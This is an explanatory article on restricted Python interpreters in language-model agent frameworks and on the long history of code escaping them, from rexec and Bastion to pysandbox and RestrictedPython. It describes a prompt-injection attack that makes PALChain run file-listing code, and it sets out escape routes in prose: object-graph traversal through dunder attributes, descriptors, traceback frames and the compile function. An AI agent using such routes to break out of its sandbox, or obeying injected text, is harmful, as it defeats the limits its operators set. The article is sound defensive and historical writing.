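# Restricted Python interpreters in language-model agent frameworks, and how code escapes them

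## Why agents run Python, and how a restricted interpreter is built

An agent framework is a software library for building applications in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web search, a database query or a calculator. Many frameworks let the model write Python code and then run it for the model, often inside the host program, which is the application that contains the agent and holds its files, keys and network access. Developers who do this usually run the code through a restricted interpreter, a component that runs Python inside the host program but refuses some operations, such as opening a file or starting another program.

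Restricted Python interpreters and escapes from them are both older than language models. A sandbox escape occurs when code in a restricted environment does something the restriction should prevent. The worst case is arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any instruction with the host program's permissions. If an agent reads web pages or takes questions from the public, an attacker can use such an escape to take control of the machine by supplying only text.

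### Arithmetic first

One early reason to run model-written code was that language models were bad at arithmetic. In 2022 the usual way to have a model solve a maths word problem was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning in sentences before answering. Models often set up the steps correctly but miscalculated. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) proposed program-aided language models, in which the model writes the steps as a program and an ordinary Python interpreter does the calculating.

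In the PAL paper's running example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes that 5 + 6 = 11, while with PAL it writes three lines of Python that set `tennis_balls` to 5, `bought_balls` to 2 * 3, and `answer` to the sum of the two. The prompt includes a few problems worked this way without their final answers, so that the model learns to write the program and leave the calculation to the interpreter. The model puts any explanation in comments, which Python ignores. The interpreter runs the program once, after the model has finished writing it.

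On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, PAL solved 72.0% with OpenAI's Codex model, against 65.6% for chain-of-thought with the same model. Gao and colleagues then made a harder version by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. PAL's score fell to about 61% and chain-of-thought's to about 23%. In 16 of the 25 cases the researchers examined by hand, the model's reasoning was nearly identical with small and large numbers, so most of the errors came from arithmetic. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) notes that Program of Thoughts, another 2022 method, works in much the same way.

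Those margins were measured on models from 2022. The practice of handing calculation to an interpreter has outlasted the weakness it was meant to fix. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that PAL takes over the calculation but does not guarantee that the program states the problem correctly, because an interpreter runs a program whether or not it is correct. It will also run a hostile program. That hardly matters in a laboratory, where the questions come from a benchmark, but it matters in a product, where they come from strangers.

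### Tool calls as Python

Agents need to act as well as calculate, and they do so by calling tools. Commonly, the model writes a short structured message, usually in JSON, that gives the tool's name and arguments. The framework calls the tool and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next message. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, replaced these messages with Python code and named the approach CodeAct. Each tool becomes a function, and the model writes code that calls the functions it needs. The interpreter runs the code and returns the output or error message to the model, which can correct its code or carry on.

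They had several reasons. Models have seen much more code in training than any particular JSON format. Python's existing packages save developers from building every tool by hand, and its error messages help the model debug. In their experiments, the most important reason was that code has variables, conditions and loops. An agent that writes code can run two tools on each of twenty items in a single action, passing the output of one tool to the other, while a JSON agent has to go back to the model for every call.

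Wang and colleagues tested this on 82 tasks that mostly needed several tools. A GPT-4 version from late 2023 solved 74.4% of them with code, 53.7% with plain text and 52.4% with JSON. It needed about 5.5 turns on average with code and about 7.7 with either alternative. Code gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models, but that count overstates the evidence. None of the open models solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format, so a difference of a few tasks could change which format ranked first. On a separate test with one tool call at a time, where loops and variables don't help, code did about as well as the alternatives or somewhat better for most models.

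Framework developers adopted the idea of having agents write code. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, a guide to the company's agent library smolagents, uses a figure from Wang and colleagues to explain why the library's agents write Python. Open Interpreter lets a model run Python, JavaScript and shell commands on the user's computer, and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists it among systems that run code.

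By late 2025, cost was another reason for agents to write code. Providers charge for models by the token, a fragment of text, and with conventional tool calls every tool description and intermediate result passes through the model. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, published in November 2025, describes an agent that copies a meeting transcript from one service to another. The whole transcript goes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. If the agent writes code to do the copying, the transcript never enters the model's input. In Anthropic's example, letting the agent load only the tool descriptions it needs cut the token count from 150,000 to 2,000. The examples are in TypeScript, so the argument isn't specific to Python. Anthropic adds that running such code requires a secure environment with sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring, and that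 direct tool calls avoid this requirement.

### One request, from text to execution

Suppose a website offers help with maths homework and uses PALChain, a LangChain component that implements the PAL method. A visitor types a word problem. The host program inserts the text into a prepared prompt, which instructs the model to answer with Python, and sends it to the model. The model returns Python code as a string. The code has no effect on the server until the host program runs it with the Python interpreter in its own process and reads the answer.

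Prompt injection, which comes much earlier, is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. On the homework site, the developer's instructions and the visitor's question reach the model in one prompt, and the model cannot reliably separate them. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks demonstrated an attack in which the visitor, instead of entering a word problem, asks the model to start by importing Python's operating-system module and running a command that lists the server's files. The model is likely to write this code, and the host program then runs it. The researchers note that valid questions and injections are generally hard to tell apart, which is why PALChain checks the model's code rather than the visitor's question.

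An agent can run harmful code even when its user is not an attacker. Hugging Face's guide gives the example of an agent that browses the web and lands on a malicious page, whose text then becomes part of the agent's memory. The guide also lists harmful code that a model writes by mistake while trying to be helpful, and code from a model that someone has tampered with. It rates the risk of tampering as extremely low for well-known models on secure infrastructure. A restricted interpreter has to guard against all of these cases because it receives only the code, without information about who is behind it.

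### eval, exec and what a filter can check

Python has two functions that run a string as code. `eval` takes a single expression, such as `2 + 2`, and returns its value. `exec` takes whole statements, including assignments, loops and function definitions, and returns nothing. The Python documentation's *Built-in functions* page now warns that both execute arbitrary code and that calling either with untrusted input will lead to security vulnerabilities. In May 2024, DanielRuf (2024) complained in *New GitHub issue #118633 from DanielRuf* that the manual had no such warnings, after reading a blog post on how generative AI leads to code injection.

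`eval` and `exec` are built-ins, the functions that Python makes available to ordinary code by default. Others include `open`, which opens files, and `__import__`, which loads a module by name. A programmer who calls `eval` or `exec` can supply a dictionary of the names that the code may use. If the dictionary has no entry called `__builtins__`, Python adds one that points to the full set before the code runs, so even code given an empty dictionary can use every built-in. The programmer can prevent this by supplying a `__builtins__` entry with fewer functions, or none.

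A filter can also examine code before it runs. Python first parses a program into an abstract syntax tree (AST), in which every assignment, function call and variable is a separate node. For example, the Python documentation's *ast* page shows that `x = 1` becomes an assignment node with two parts, the name `x` and the constant 1. Import statements and function calls each have their own kind of node, so a filter can search for either without being misled by spacing or by the word "import" inside a text string.

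A filter can use a blocklist, which permits anything not listed, or an allowlist, which forbids anything not listed. An allowlist fails more safely, because an item left off by mistake is blocked rather than permitted. But developers can weaken an allowlist by adding to it. NCC Group's *Autonomous AI Agents* advises against using the smolagents setting that extends the import allowlist, because the additions can lead to serious vulnerabilities.

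### Three designs

In the simplest restricted interpreter, the host program parses the model-written code into a syntax tree, rejects it if the tree contains an import or a call to a function on a blocklist, and otherwise runs it with `exec` in the full Python interpreter. PALChain's validator works this way. Once the code has passed, little or nothing restrains it, and the check covers only what is visible in the source. Python code can do many things through strings. For example, the built-in function `getattr` fetches an attribute (a value or function attached to an object) whose name it receives as a string, and the documentation describes `getattr(x, "name")` as equivalent to `x.name`. The dotted form appears in the syntax tree as an attribute node, while the `getattr` form appears as a function call with a string argument. If the program assembles that string from fragments while it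 runs, the forbidden name appears nowhere in the tree.

In a second design, the model writes a formula instead of a program, and the agent passes it to a library that calls `eval`. Real Python, a tutorial site, lists evaluating mathematical expressions from strings among the most common uses of `eval`. This design looks like the most limited one, because an expression cannot contain an `import` or `def` statement. The agent's developer may not know that the library calls `eval`. Where evaluation is restricted, this is commonly done by removing the built-ins. The idea dates back to at least 2001, when Arcege's *Beware eval()*, a message to a mailing list for people learning Python, recommended emptying the namespaces and called the result "fairly safe".

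The third design uses neither function. The host program parses the code and runs it node by node, with an evaluator that the framework's developers wrote in Python. When this evaluator reaches the last line of the tennis-ball program, it finds an addition node, looks up the two names in its own table of variables, adds the values and stores the sum. It can apply a rule at every step as the program runs, and it raises an error for any kind of operation its developers have not defined. The local executor in smolagents works this way. It also has an import allowlist and a cap on the number of operations, which stops endless loops.

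That is an improvement over inspecting the code only once. But the numbers, lists and functions the evaluator handles are still ordinary Python objects in the host program's memory, as in the other two designs. When the code reads an attribute of a list, the evaluator has to fetch it from an actual Python list.

### The object graph

The Python documentation describes all data in a program, including code, as objects or relations between objects. A program can follow references from an object it already holds to other objects, and the set of all the objects it can reach this way is called the object graph. Some of the most useful references are dunder attributes, named after the double underscores at each end, which expose or control the language's internals.

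The standard demonstration, in Ned Batchelder's *Eval really is dangerous* (2012), starts with an empty tuple, which is a fixed list with nothing in it. A program can create one by typing two parentheses, without using any name, so an interpreter can't block it by removing names.

1. The tuple has an attribute `__class__`, which leads to its class, `tuple`.
2. That class has an attribute `__base__`, which leads to the class it derives from. This is `object`, the ancestor of every other class in Python.
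3. `object` has a method `__subclasses__`, which returns a list of the classes that derive from it.

The list contains classes that the host program has loaded for its own purposes, including many that the restricted code was never supposed to have. According to the official description, added to the manual in Python's *r70649* (2009), the method returns only a class's immediate subclasses that are still alive, so Batchelder's description of it as a list of all the subclasses is slightly too broad. A program can, however, reach deeper subclasses by calling the method again on each class in the list. Murray (2017) explained on Python's bug tracker that a class appears there only after Python has executed its definition. The contents therefore depend on the host program, and a large application with many packages loaded offers more classes than a bare interpreter does.

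This defeats a filter that only removes names. Taking `open` out of the built-ins removes the name, but the function is still in memory and other parts of the host program still refer to it. Code that can follow references can look for another way to reach it. Ewing (2010), in *Use eval() safely?*, gave the same explanation on the Python mailing list, describing how code can start with any object, climb to `object`, and come down to any built-in class in the system. Python's documentation now states that a changed `__builtins__`, which programmers used to rely on for security, "is not a security mechanism".

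The obvious fix is to forbid dunder attributes. Ewing recalled a scheme that did this, and he thought that, combined with a suitably restricted set of built-ins, it blocked this escape route and some others. Batchelder guessed that code without any double underscores might be safe, then added "Maybe...". One of his readers proposed building the underscores from smaller strings and passing the result to `eval`. Another correctly replied that this fails if `eval` has been removed along with the other built-ins. A ban on dunder attributes therefore works only if the code can't reach any other function that looks up an attribute by a name given as a string, and the filter's author has to find every such function.

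Not all dangerous attributes have underscores at both ends. Hugging Face's guide warns that Python's `random` module, which most people would allow without a second thought, holds a reference to the operating-system module under the name `_os`. Every module a framework permits, and every tool it gives the code, is another possible starting point for following references to something dangerous.

Developers can restrict the language so much that code has no way to reach dangerous objects. Python's built-in `literal_eval` function accepts only literals, such as numbers, pieces of text and lists of these. It follows no attributes, calls no functions and cannot look up a variable, so it could not run the code for the problem about Roger's tennis balls. The Python documentation no longer describes it as safe. The maintainers removed that claim because the function can crash the interpreter, commenting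 that it "was never really safe". Batchelder told a reader who kept sending him improved blocklists that such a filter might work if it permits so little that the result is uninteresting. That would not suit an agent framework, since the reason to let models write code is that code can do a lot.

### Inside the host program or outside it

All three designs run the code inside the host program. Isolated execution runs it in a separate process, container, virtual machine or runtime that does not share the host program's objects. The model-written code can then follow any reference and find only what is in its own environment. The operating system or virtual machine, rather than Python, now limits what the code can do, and those limits depend on which files, network connections and secrets someone has made available to it. Isolation does not protect the resources made available this way. For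 example, if a developer copies an access key into the container, the code in the container can use it.

Hugging Face's guide states that isolation is the only way to run model-written code securely, but it gives the local executor as the default. A later reference page, *Python code executors*, says this executor restricts imports and built-ins but "is not a security sandbox".

Agent frameworks run generated code in the host program largely for convenience. The code can use the agent's tools and variables directly, and it starts at once with nothing to install. An isolated environment has to be set up, and data has to be moved in and out of it. In version 1.13 of smolagents, the simple remote option sent only the generated code to an outside sandbox and brought back only the output. It rightly kept the user's secrets out of the sandbox, but this meant an agent there had no credentials to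 call a second model, so setups with several agents did not work with this option. Developers could instead move the entire agent into the sandbox, but the guide's example of this also passes in the access token.

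## Python's rexec and Bastion modules and their withdrawal in 2003

Python's standard library once included a restricted interpreter. The `rexec` module ran untrusted code, and the `Bastion` module gave that code limited access to an object. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, disabled both in January 2003, after changes to the language had opened security holes that its developers did not have the resources to fix.

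Grail, a web browser written entirely in Python, was one program that relied on them. It could run Python applets, small programs that it downloaded from web pages. Users who opened a page did not know who had written its applet, yet the applet ran inside a program that could read and delete their files. According to Python's *rexec*, the module's manual page, Grail used `rexec` as the foundation for its applet support.

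### The padded cell

*Restricted Execution*, the Python manual's chapter on the two modules, describes how trusted code, called the supervisor, creates a "padded cell" and runs untrusted code inside it. The untrusted code can reach files and other sensitive resources only through functions that the supervisor provides. It can create further cells within its own, but never with more privileges than it has. The chapter uses the term "restricted execution" rather than "safe-Python" because true safety is hard to define and depends on how the supervisor sets up the cell.

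Functions inside the cell kept their usual names, so programmers had no special functions to learn. An applet called `open` as any Python program would, but ran the supervisor's version, which might refuse to write or might treat one directory as if it were the whole disk.

Restricted execution depends on the `__builtins__` dictionary. Van Rossum (2003), in *Capabilities*, explained the method on the python-dev mailing list. The supervisor writes a version of `open` that can only read, and puts it in a dictionary with harmless functions such as `len` and `range`. It then makes this dictionary the `__builtins__` entry of a new namespace, which it passes to `exec`. When the untrusted code calls `open`, Python looks the name up there and finds the read-only version. The supervisor can control imports the same way, because every import statement calls the built-in `__import__`. Van Rossum thought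 of code as a passive set of instructions, with no authority except what it derives from the built-ins it receives.

With `rexec`, the supervisor created an `RExec` object and gave it the untrusted code as a string. By default, the object replaced three built-ins, `open`, `reload` and `__import__`, with controlled versions. This was a blocklist, which the manual justifies on the grounds that "by far the majority of built-in functions are harmless". The controlled `open` let code read any file but write to none, a permissive default for untrusted code.

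`rexec` used an allowlist of 18 built-in modules, including `math` and `time`. Code that imported the operating-system module got a reduced copy with 15 names, mostly for looking up information such as the current directory or the size of a file.

Many modules written in Python open files themselves, so `rexec` loaded fresh copies of Python modules inside the cell, as if they were untrusted too. Van Rossum's example was `zipfile`, which reads and writes compressed archives. The copy in the cell called the supervisor's `open`, so an applet could not use `zipfile` to reach a file that it could not open directly. Van Rossum noted that the separate copy also prevented untrusted code from tampering with variables that mattered to the trusted program.

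A supervisor could change these rules by subclassing `RExec`. The manual's example allows writing only under `/tmp`. It checks that the path starts with `/tmp/` and rejects paths that step up to a parent directory. This test rejects some harmless paths, but according to the manual, simple code that is sometimes too strict may be preferable to general code with a subtle hole when security is at stake. Grail's developers used another adjustable part, which finds and reads modules, to let applets import code from a web address.

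According to the manual, `rexec` also did not stop code from using up all the memory or processor time, and restricted code could shut down the whole program unless the supervisor caught the exit request.

### Restricted mode and Bastion

Replacing the built-ins is not enough, because code can follow references from one object to another. In the Python of that time, a function's `func_globals` attribute pointed to the global names of the module that defined it. If that module was trusted, its globals led to the real `open`. Van Rossum considered the real problem to be that "harmful access may be granted via innocent-looking access".

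Python's developers therefore added a second layer of protection, inside the interpreter. Python compared the `__builtins__` object of the running code with the standard one. If the supervisor had supplied a different dictionary, even one with identical contents, the code ran in restricted mode. Code in this mode could not access `func_globals` or `__dict__`, the dictionary in which a class or an instance stores its attributes. In *Capabilities in Python*, van Rossum (2003) asked people to distinguish the two layers and to say "rexec" only for the module. Zope, a web application server written in Python, used the interpreter's restricted mode without the module.

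With these attributes hidden, a supervisor could give untrusted code a function that the code could call but not inspect. Restricted code could still read every attribute of an instance of an ordinary class, however. If a browser passed an applet an object for the current window, and that object held a reference to the browser, the applet could use that reference to reach the browser.

`Bastion` let a supervisor give an applet limited access to an object by wrapping it. Whenever the applet requested an attribute, the wrapper passed the name to a filter function, which by default rejected names starting with an underscore. The applet could use approved methods but could not access data attributes. The wrapper still had to keep a reference to the original object and relied on restricted mode to hide it, so a hole in restricted mode also made `Bastion` insecure.

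### What Python 2.2 broke

Some holes were unrelated to the later changes. By August 2002 developers knew that restricted code could escape by deleting `__builtins__` from its own namespace. Python then restored the full set of built-ins, so the next code the supervisor ran in that namespace was unrestricted. In *Security hole in rexec?*, van Rossum (2002) replied that this had been common knowledge for a while and repeated his usual advice, "don't trust rexec". His correspondent objected that the public manual, by describing minor weaknesses in detail, implied that there were no major ones. The correspondent drafted a warning about "known vulnerabilities", van Rossum agreed to it, and the manual for Python 2 still carries it almost word for word.

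That hole was easily fixed by restoring the restricted dictionary before each run. Python 2.2, released in December 2001, created a more fundamental problem. Earlier versions had kept built-in types, such as lists and files, separate from the classes that programmers wrote. Python 2.2 began to merge the two by introducing new-style classes, which derive from `object` and behave like built-in types. Old-style classes still worked, and restricted mode's checks had been designed for them.

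Samuele Pedroni, a Python developer, reported the mismatch on 14 December 2002 in *known obvious thing or bug (rexec)?* (Pedroni, 2002). Pedroni ran two nearly identical programs under `rexec`, each of which defined an empty class and then set an attribute on it. Python stopped the program that used an old-style class, with the message that classes are read-only in restricted mode, but allowed the assignment in the one that used a new-style class. Two days later Pedroni added that basically none of the checks for old-style classes applied to new-style ones, including the check that hid `__dict__`.

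This mattered most when the supervisor passed one of its own classes into the cell, because restricted code could alter the class and the trusted program would go on using the altered version. Van Rossum noted that restricted code could not modify the built-in types; the vulnerability would have been much worse if it could. The old protection had already been weak. In the *Capabilities* discussion, Pedroni (2003) observed that restricted code had always been able to replace a method on a single old-style instance, even though the class was read-only.

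Martin v. Loewis (2004) wrote in *Creating a capabilities-based restricted execution system* that the biggest problem was that new-style classes can also be used to create objects. The built-in function `type` returns the class of any object, and calling the class creates another instance. If the supervisor opens a file and passes it to untrusted code, the code can get the file's class and call it with a different file name, without calling the restricted `open`. According to v. Loewis, Python had an extra safeguard for this case, but other classes might present the same problem.

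A third way to escape was to have trusted code read the forbidden attributes. New-style classes can have descriptors, which are objects that run code when a program reads a particular attribute. Jeremy Hylton (2003), in *rexec.py unuseable*, wrote that untrusted code could use descriptors to run its own code without restriction. Pedroni had demonstrated such an attack in March 2003, two months after van Rossum disabled the modules. His target was a prototype interpreter from Zope that relied on the same restricted mode.

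In Pedroni's demonstration, the untrusted code caught an error whose class the trusted program had defined. That class had a method that converted the error to text by reading its `message` attribute. Pedroni's code created a similar error object with a descriptor in place of the message, then called the trusted method on it. When the method read the attribute, the descriptor fetched the `func_globals` of a trusted function. Python allowed the access because it checked whether the running code was restricted and found the trusted method. Pedroni's code now had the trusted module's global names, and it used one of them to shut the program down.

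Jim Fulton of Zope Corporation replied that the prototype was incomplete and that nobody was using it yet. This is a fair point about Zope, but restricted mode had still failed to do its job. Pedroni also escaped through a function that only compared a piece of text and returned one of two words, so the supervisor did not need to expose anything that looked sensitive. Six years later, van Rossum (2009) recalled in *Challenge* the trick of getting the supervisor to call one of its own functions with arguments from the untrusted code.

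### Repair or removal

Van Rossum's first reaction to Pedroni's report was that a fix would probably be simple. But he was inclined to remove `rexec` altogether, since "it's never going to be safe" and he doubted that it was useful otherwise. When asked, van Rossum (2002) said he meant all the restricted features as well as the module. He expected that, without several orders of magnitude more review and testing, someone would believe the features were secure, use them to protect real data and suffer a break-in. He pointed out that people still found holes in Java's security features, which had received far more scrutiny.

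The correspondent who had asked wanted to save the scheme. He argued that the known problems came from rare, major changes, such as the merging of types and classes, and would become less frequent as the language matured. "As far as you know," van Rossum replied. "Every change is a potential security hole." Van Rossum recommended a separate "secure Python" project because he did not think the core language would ever change slowly enough for fixes to keep up.

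His correspondent may have been right that the merging was exceptional, but the underlying dispute was about how much code someone would have to check, a problem Hylton described in the March discussion. Restricted mode worked by disabling features throughout the interpreter, so everyone who worked on a feature for inspecting objects had to think about security, and "most of the core interpreter" had to be free of mistakes. Andrew Kuchling wrote in the final version of his how-to document on restricted execution that `rexec` had "never been exhaustively audited" and that no one had updated it for new-style classes. *Remove rexec howto; it's kind of pointless now* (Kuchling, 2005) later deleted that notice.

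Hylton preferred wrappers like Zope's. A Zope wrapper, or proxy, controls every access to the object inside it and wraps most of the results, so the security code stays in one small library. Ka-Ping Yee, another participant, thought it better to start with an interpreter in which everything is secure than to wrap objects one by one. Van Rossum replied that Python did not have such an interpreter.

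Fulton conceded that wrapping an error object breaks Python's error handling, which is why Zope still needed restricted mode for errors. Pedroni's first attack had exploited these same objects. Van Rossum (2003) had already warned in *Whither rexec?* that proxies are safe only if there are no back doors around them, and that the code for new-style classes had added too many.

### The withdrawal

Kuchling withdrew his how-to on 17 December 2002, three days after Pedroni's report. On 6 January 2003, van Rossum announced in *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py* (2003) that he would disable both modules in the next alpha of Python 2.3 and in version 2.2.3. He urged anyone who was running anonymously submitted code with them to stop immediately. He wrote that older versions of Python also had known security problems, but that the holes in 2.2 were "big enough to drive an airplane carrier through".

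Despite the title of his message, van Rossum left the files in place, but he added a line to each that stopped the program with the error "This code is not secure in Python 2.2 and 2.3". His log entry, *python/dist/src/Lib rexec.py,1.46,1.47* (gvanrossum, 2003), begins "Sabotage rexec.py". In *python-dev Summary for 2003-01-01 through 2003-01-15*, Skip Montanaro (2003) expected this to be the most significant incompatibility in Python 2.3. The manual pages stayed to help people reading old programs, and the developers removed `rexec` completely in Python 3.0. The interpreter's restricted mode outlasted the working module, and van Rossum (2009) was still discussing a proposal to add more checks to it.

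Going back to an older Python was unlikely to help. When someone asked in December 2003 why the developers did not restore the `rexec` code from version 2.0, Montanaro (2003), in *rexec.py unuseable*, replied that as far as he knew it had been broken then too, and that later changes had only made it easier to exploit. David Wheeler, in the *Python* chapter of his guide to secure programming, calls the flaws in both modules unfixable and advises against using them for security in any version.

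### Programs that had relied on rexec

The withdrawal left some programmers without a replacement. In *Security and the rexec module*, Willian Germano (2003) passed the "bad news" to the people working on Python support in Blender, a 3D graphics program, and suggested that they keep looking for something else. Russell Owen (2003) had used `rexec` to read simple dictionaries of numbers and strings from text. In *Python 2.3b1*, he said he would use `eval` now that `rexec` no longer worked, and asked whether anyone knew of a safer way. The "what's new" document for the 2.3b1 test release mentioned the change, but the manual page for `rexec` did not.

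The consequences were greater for PostgreSQL, a database system. Its PL/Python component runs functions written in Python inside the database server. PostgreSQL treats a language as trusted if ordinary users may write functions in it, and as untrusted if only superusers (administrators with full rights) may. PL/Python counted as trusted because it ran functions through `rexec`.

In May 2003, just before Python 2.2.3 was released, Sean Reifschneider warned the PostgreSQL developers in *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+* that PL/Python would probably stop working. He said the existing holes might already let a database user take over the operating-system account that ran the server. One option was to remove `rexec` and let PL/Python code do anything that account could do.

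Tom Lane, a leading PostgreSQL developer, replied that they would then have to reclassify the language as untrusted, making it much less useful. Few database administrators "of average paranoia levels", he wrote, want to give their users superuser access. Van Rossum answered that those administrators should not trust `rexec` either, at least from Python 2.2 onwards, because there were "quite a few known attacks". He said that fixing it would require seriously rethinking the new class system, and that nobody had volunteered. He preferred to say openly that Python had no secure restricted mode. He added that they could go back to Python 2.1.3, although his own January announcement had said that older versions had security problems too.

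Lane accepted this and saw two choices, to make PL/Python untrusted or to remove it. Reifschneider did not know PostgreSQL's code well enough to write the change quickly. Another user, Tilo Schwarz, asked the developers not to remove the language. He and his colleagues trusted one another and were waiting for an untrusted version that would let their database functions read and write files. PostgreSQL 7.4, released in November 2003, offered PL/Python only as an untrusted language.

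## Two later attempts, pysandbox and RestrictedPython

After `rexec`, the standard library offered no way to run untrusted Python inside a larger program. Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, spent three years on pysandbox, which hid dangerous attributes from untrusted code. He declared it broken in 2013. RestrictedPython, which came out of the Zope project, is still in use. It rewrites untrusted code before running it, so that each attribute access goes through a function the host program supplies.

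### Hiding attributes in CPython

A developer called Tav wrote a sandbox, `safelite.py`, that hid sensitive attributes to keep trusted and untrusted code apart, and challenged Python's core developers to break it. The sandbox was soon broken. In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) recalled that he still thought Tav had found something interesting and that people needed a way to sandbox Python. Stinner added more protections and released pysandbox 1.0 in June 2010.

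pysandbox ran untrusted code in a new, empty namespace inside CPython, the standard Python interpreter, which is written in C. In *Python jails* (2011), Stinner described an allowlist for built-ins and a blocklist for the attributes of objects. A developer can go through the built-ins one by one and decide which to permit. Attributes are harder, because every type of object has its own and ordinary programs use them constantly. Any dangerous attribute that Stinner overlooked therefore stayed available.

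Stinner used pysandbox to build a bot for a French Python chat channel that ran code people sent it. Most of its users were hackers trying to escape the sandbox. Stinner hoped to put pysandbox into CPython itself once it was safe and stable. As a first step, he proposed adding a dictionary type that code could not modify, but this was rejected. In *Sandboxing Python*, he had argued that bugs in the interpreter were no reason to give up on hardening it. He pointed out that PHP had a poor security record and a broken "safe mode", yet people ran it on public web servers and worked on making it harder to exploit.

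### How code got out

The first escape came three months after the release. Untrusted code could modify the `__builtins__` dictionary and so tamper with the sandbox's own functions. Stinner wanted to use a custom type for it, but CPython required a real dictionary, so he blocked common operations that remove entries, such as `del` and `pop`. Someone then found that a dictionary's `__init__` method could also change its contents, and Stinner blocked that too.

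Seven months later, Stinner removed the time limit because it could not interrupt heavy calculations in C functions. He blocked the `__bases__` attribute of classes because code could use it to crash CPython, then had to unblock it for Python 2.5 because of a different bug. He also blocked access to the default values of functions, although he knew of no way to escape through them.

In late 2013 a security challenge targeted pysandbox, and within a day participants found two more vulnerabilities. One used `compile`, a built-in function that prepares source text for running and takes a file name to use in error messages. If the text contains a syntax error, the error report displays the faulty line, which Python reads from the named file. Untrusted code could therefore read a file line by line without calling `open`.

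The other vulnerability used stack frames. For each function call in progress, Python keeps a frame that holds the function's variables and a link to the caller's frame. The untrusted code obtained a traceback, the record of where an error occurred, and followed it to a frame. It then followed the links from caller to caller until it reached the trusted program, and read one of that program's global variables. Version 1.5.1 blocked `compile` by default, along with the three attributes that made this escape possible.

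### Why Stinner gave up

Stinner took the `compile` flaw as proof that a sandbox inside CPython could not work. He had blocked `open` and the file type, but an unrelated function still gave access to files. Removing source lines from CPython's error reports would have been unacceptable. A reviewer would have had to check the whole Python core, and two of its directories alone held more than 126,000 lines of C in version 3.4. Hylton had made the same objection to restricted mode ten years earlier.

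Stinner thought that a great deal of work might produce enough protections but that the result would be useless. Programs in the sandbox could not delete an entry from a dictionary. The host program could not pass its objects into the sandbox, because pysandbox had no way to wrap arbitrary objects safely. Developers could not switch off the protections that got in their way, since the sandbox needed all of them. He concluded that pysandbox was impractical for anything more complex than evaluating `1+(2*3)`.

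He had started writing a version that ran the code in a separate process, mainly so that a crash there would not also crash the application. This also made it easier to limit memory, running time and output. But the host program had to convert every object to bytes to pass it between the processes, and errors in the sandboxed code became harder to trace.

pysandbox was a hobby project, and a larger team would probably have found some of these holes sooner. That would not have made the interpreter any smaller. Stinner now recommended putting the whole Python process in an external sandbox, for example with seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts what a process can ask of the operating system. The pysandbox project page gives the same advice, "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite!" PyPy, another implementation of Python, already offered a version that ran as a separate process and sent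 all its input and output through a trusted program, which decided what to allow.

Replying to Stinner, Nick Coghlan (2013) wrote that the only sandboxes he "even remotely" trusted were platform-level ones, such as those in Linux. He thought even Lua, which gives attackers much less to work with than Python does, was hard to secure within a process.

In another message in the thread, a participant suggested that a limited, well-defined subset of Python might work, and mentioned Zope's long experience with restricted code. They recommended first deciding what the sandboxed code needed to do, and asked whether it needed frames or `compile`.

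### Rewriting an attribute access

RestrictedPython combines a subset of Python with a reduced set of built-ins. According to its *idea.rst*, it also lets developers define a policy for attribute access. The host program passes the untrusted source to `compile_restricted`, which rejects code outside the subset and replaces sensitive operations with calls to guard functions. The host then runs the result with Python's ordinary `exec`.

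RestrictedPython's *Policies & builtins* shows what happens to a function containing this line:

```python
x.foo = x.foo + x[0]
```

After restricted compilation, the line is roughly equivalent to this:

```python
_write_(x).foo = _getattr_(x, 'foo') + _getitem_(x, 0)
```

The original line reads `x.foo` directly, while the rewritten line calls `_getattr_` with the object `x` and the string `'foo'`. The host program supplies this function, which can return the attribute or raise an error. `_getitem_` does the same for the first item of `x`. Before the assignment, `_write_` receives `x` and returns it only if the code may modify it.

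RestrictedPython's *Basic usage* explains that loops go through a guard called `_getiter_`. Another guard handles unpacking a sequence into several variables. `print` goes through a function supplied by the host, which can collect the text instead of displaying it.

The default version of `_getattr_` blocks access to any attribute whose name starts with an underscore. Code that tries to traverse the object graph from an empty tuple therefore fails at its first step, `__class__`.

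### What a guard can see

A syntax-tree filter can detect that a program reads an attribute called `foo`, but often not which object the program will read it from. A guard runs when the access happens and receives the object, so the host can allow an operation on one object and refuse it on another. Plone, a content management system built on Zope, uses this kind of control for restricted scripts that people add through Zope's web interface. According to Plone's *Sandboxing and RestrictedPython*, the system checks every function call in these scripts against a security manager, but runs add-ons as normal Python.

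A guard also receives the complete name of an attribute, even if the program assembled it from fragments. An attacker therefore can't use `getattr` to hide a name from the guard, as they could from a source filter, provided that the host replaces Python's `getattr` with a guarded one. RestrictedPython supplies `safer_getattr` for this purpose, but that function also had weaknesses. The change log on the project's page in the Python package index, PyPI's *RestrictedPython*, records a fix in August 2024 for a possible escape through `safer_getattr`. The next release, in September, gave the function the same level of protection as direct attribute access.

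The maintainers also decide which new syntax to admit. They allowed the `...` statement in May 2019, withdrew it that September because they had not checked its security implications, and allowed it again in May 2026. New syntax does not enter the subset automatically, which partly answers van Rossum's warning that every change to Python is a potential security hole. But Python's developers also add attributes to existing objects, and code can use those without any new syntax.

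For all this, the project describes RestrictedPython as "not a sandbox system or a secured environment".

### The advisories since 2023

GCVE's *Restrictedpython*, a collection of public vulnerability records, lists six flaws since 2023.

| Identifier | Kind of flaw | Fixed in | CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-37271 | Stack frames reachable through generators | 5.3 and 6.1 | 9.9 |
| CVE-2023-41039 | String formatting | 5.4 and 6.2 | 8.3 |
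| CVE-2024-47532 | Error objects and the `string` module | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| CVE-2025-22153 | Exception groups | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| CVE-2026-55830 | Replacement of guard functions | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| CVE-2026-76825 | The `string` module's `Formatter` | 8.4 | 8.4 |

The 8.7 score in OSV's *CVE-2024-47532* (2024) comes from a newer version of the scoring system, so it is not directly comparable with the 7.9 or the 8.3 for the guard-replacement flaw.

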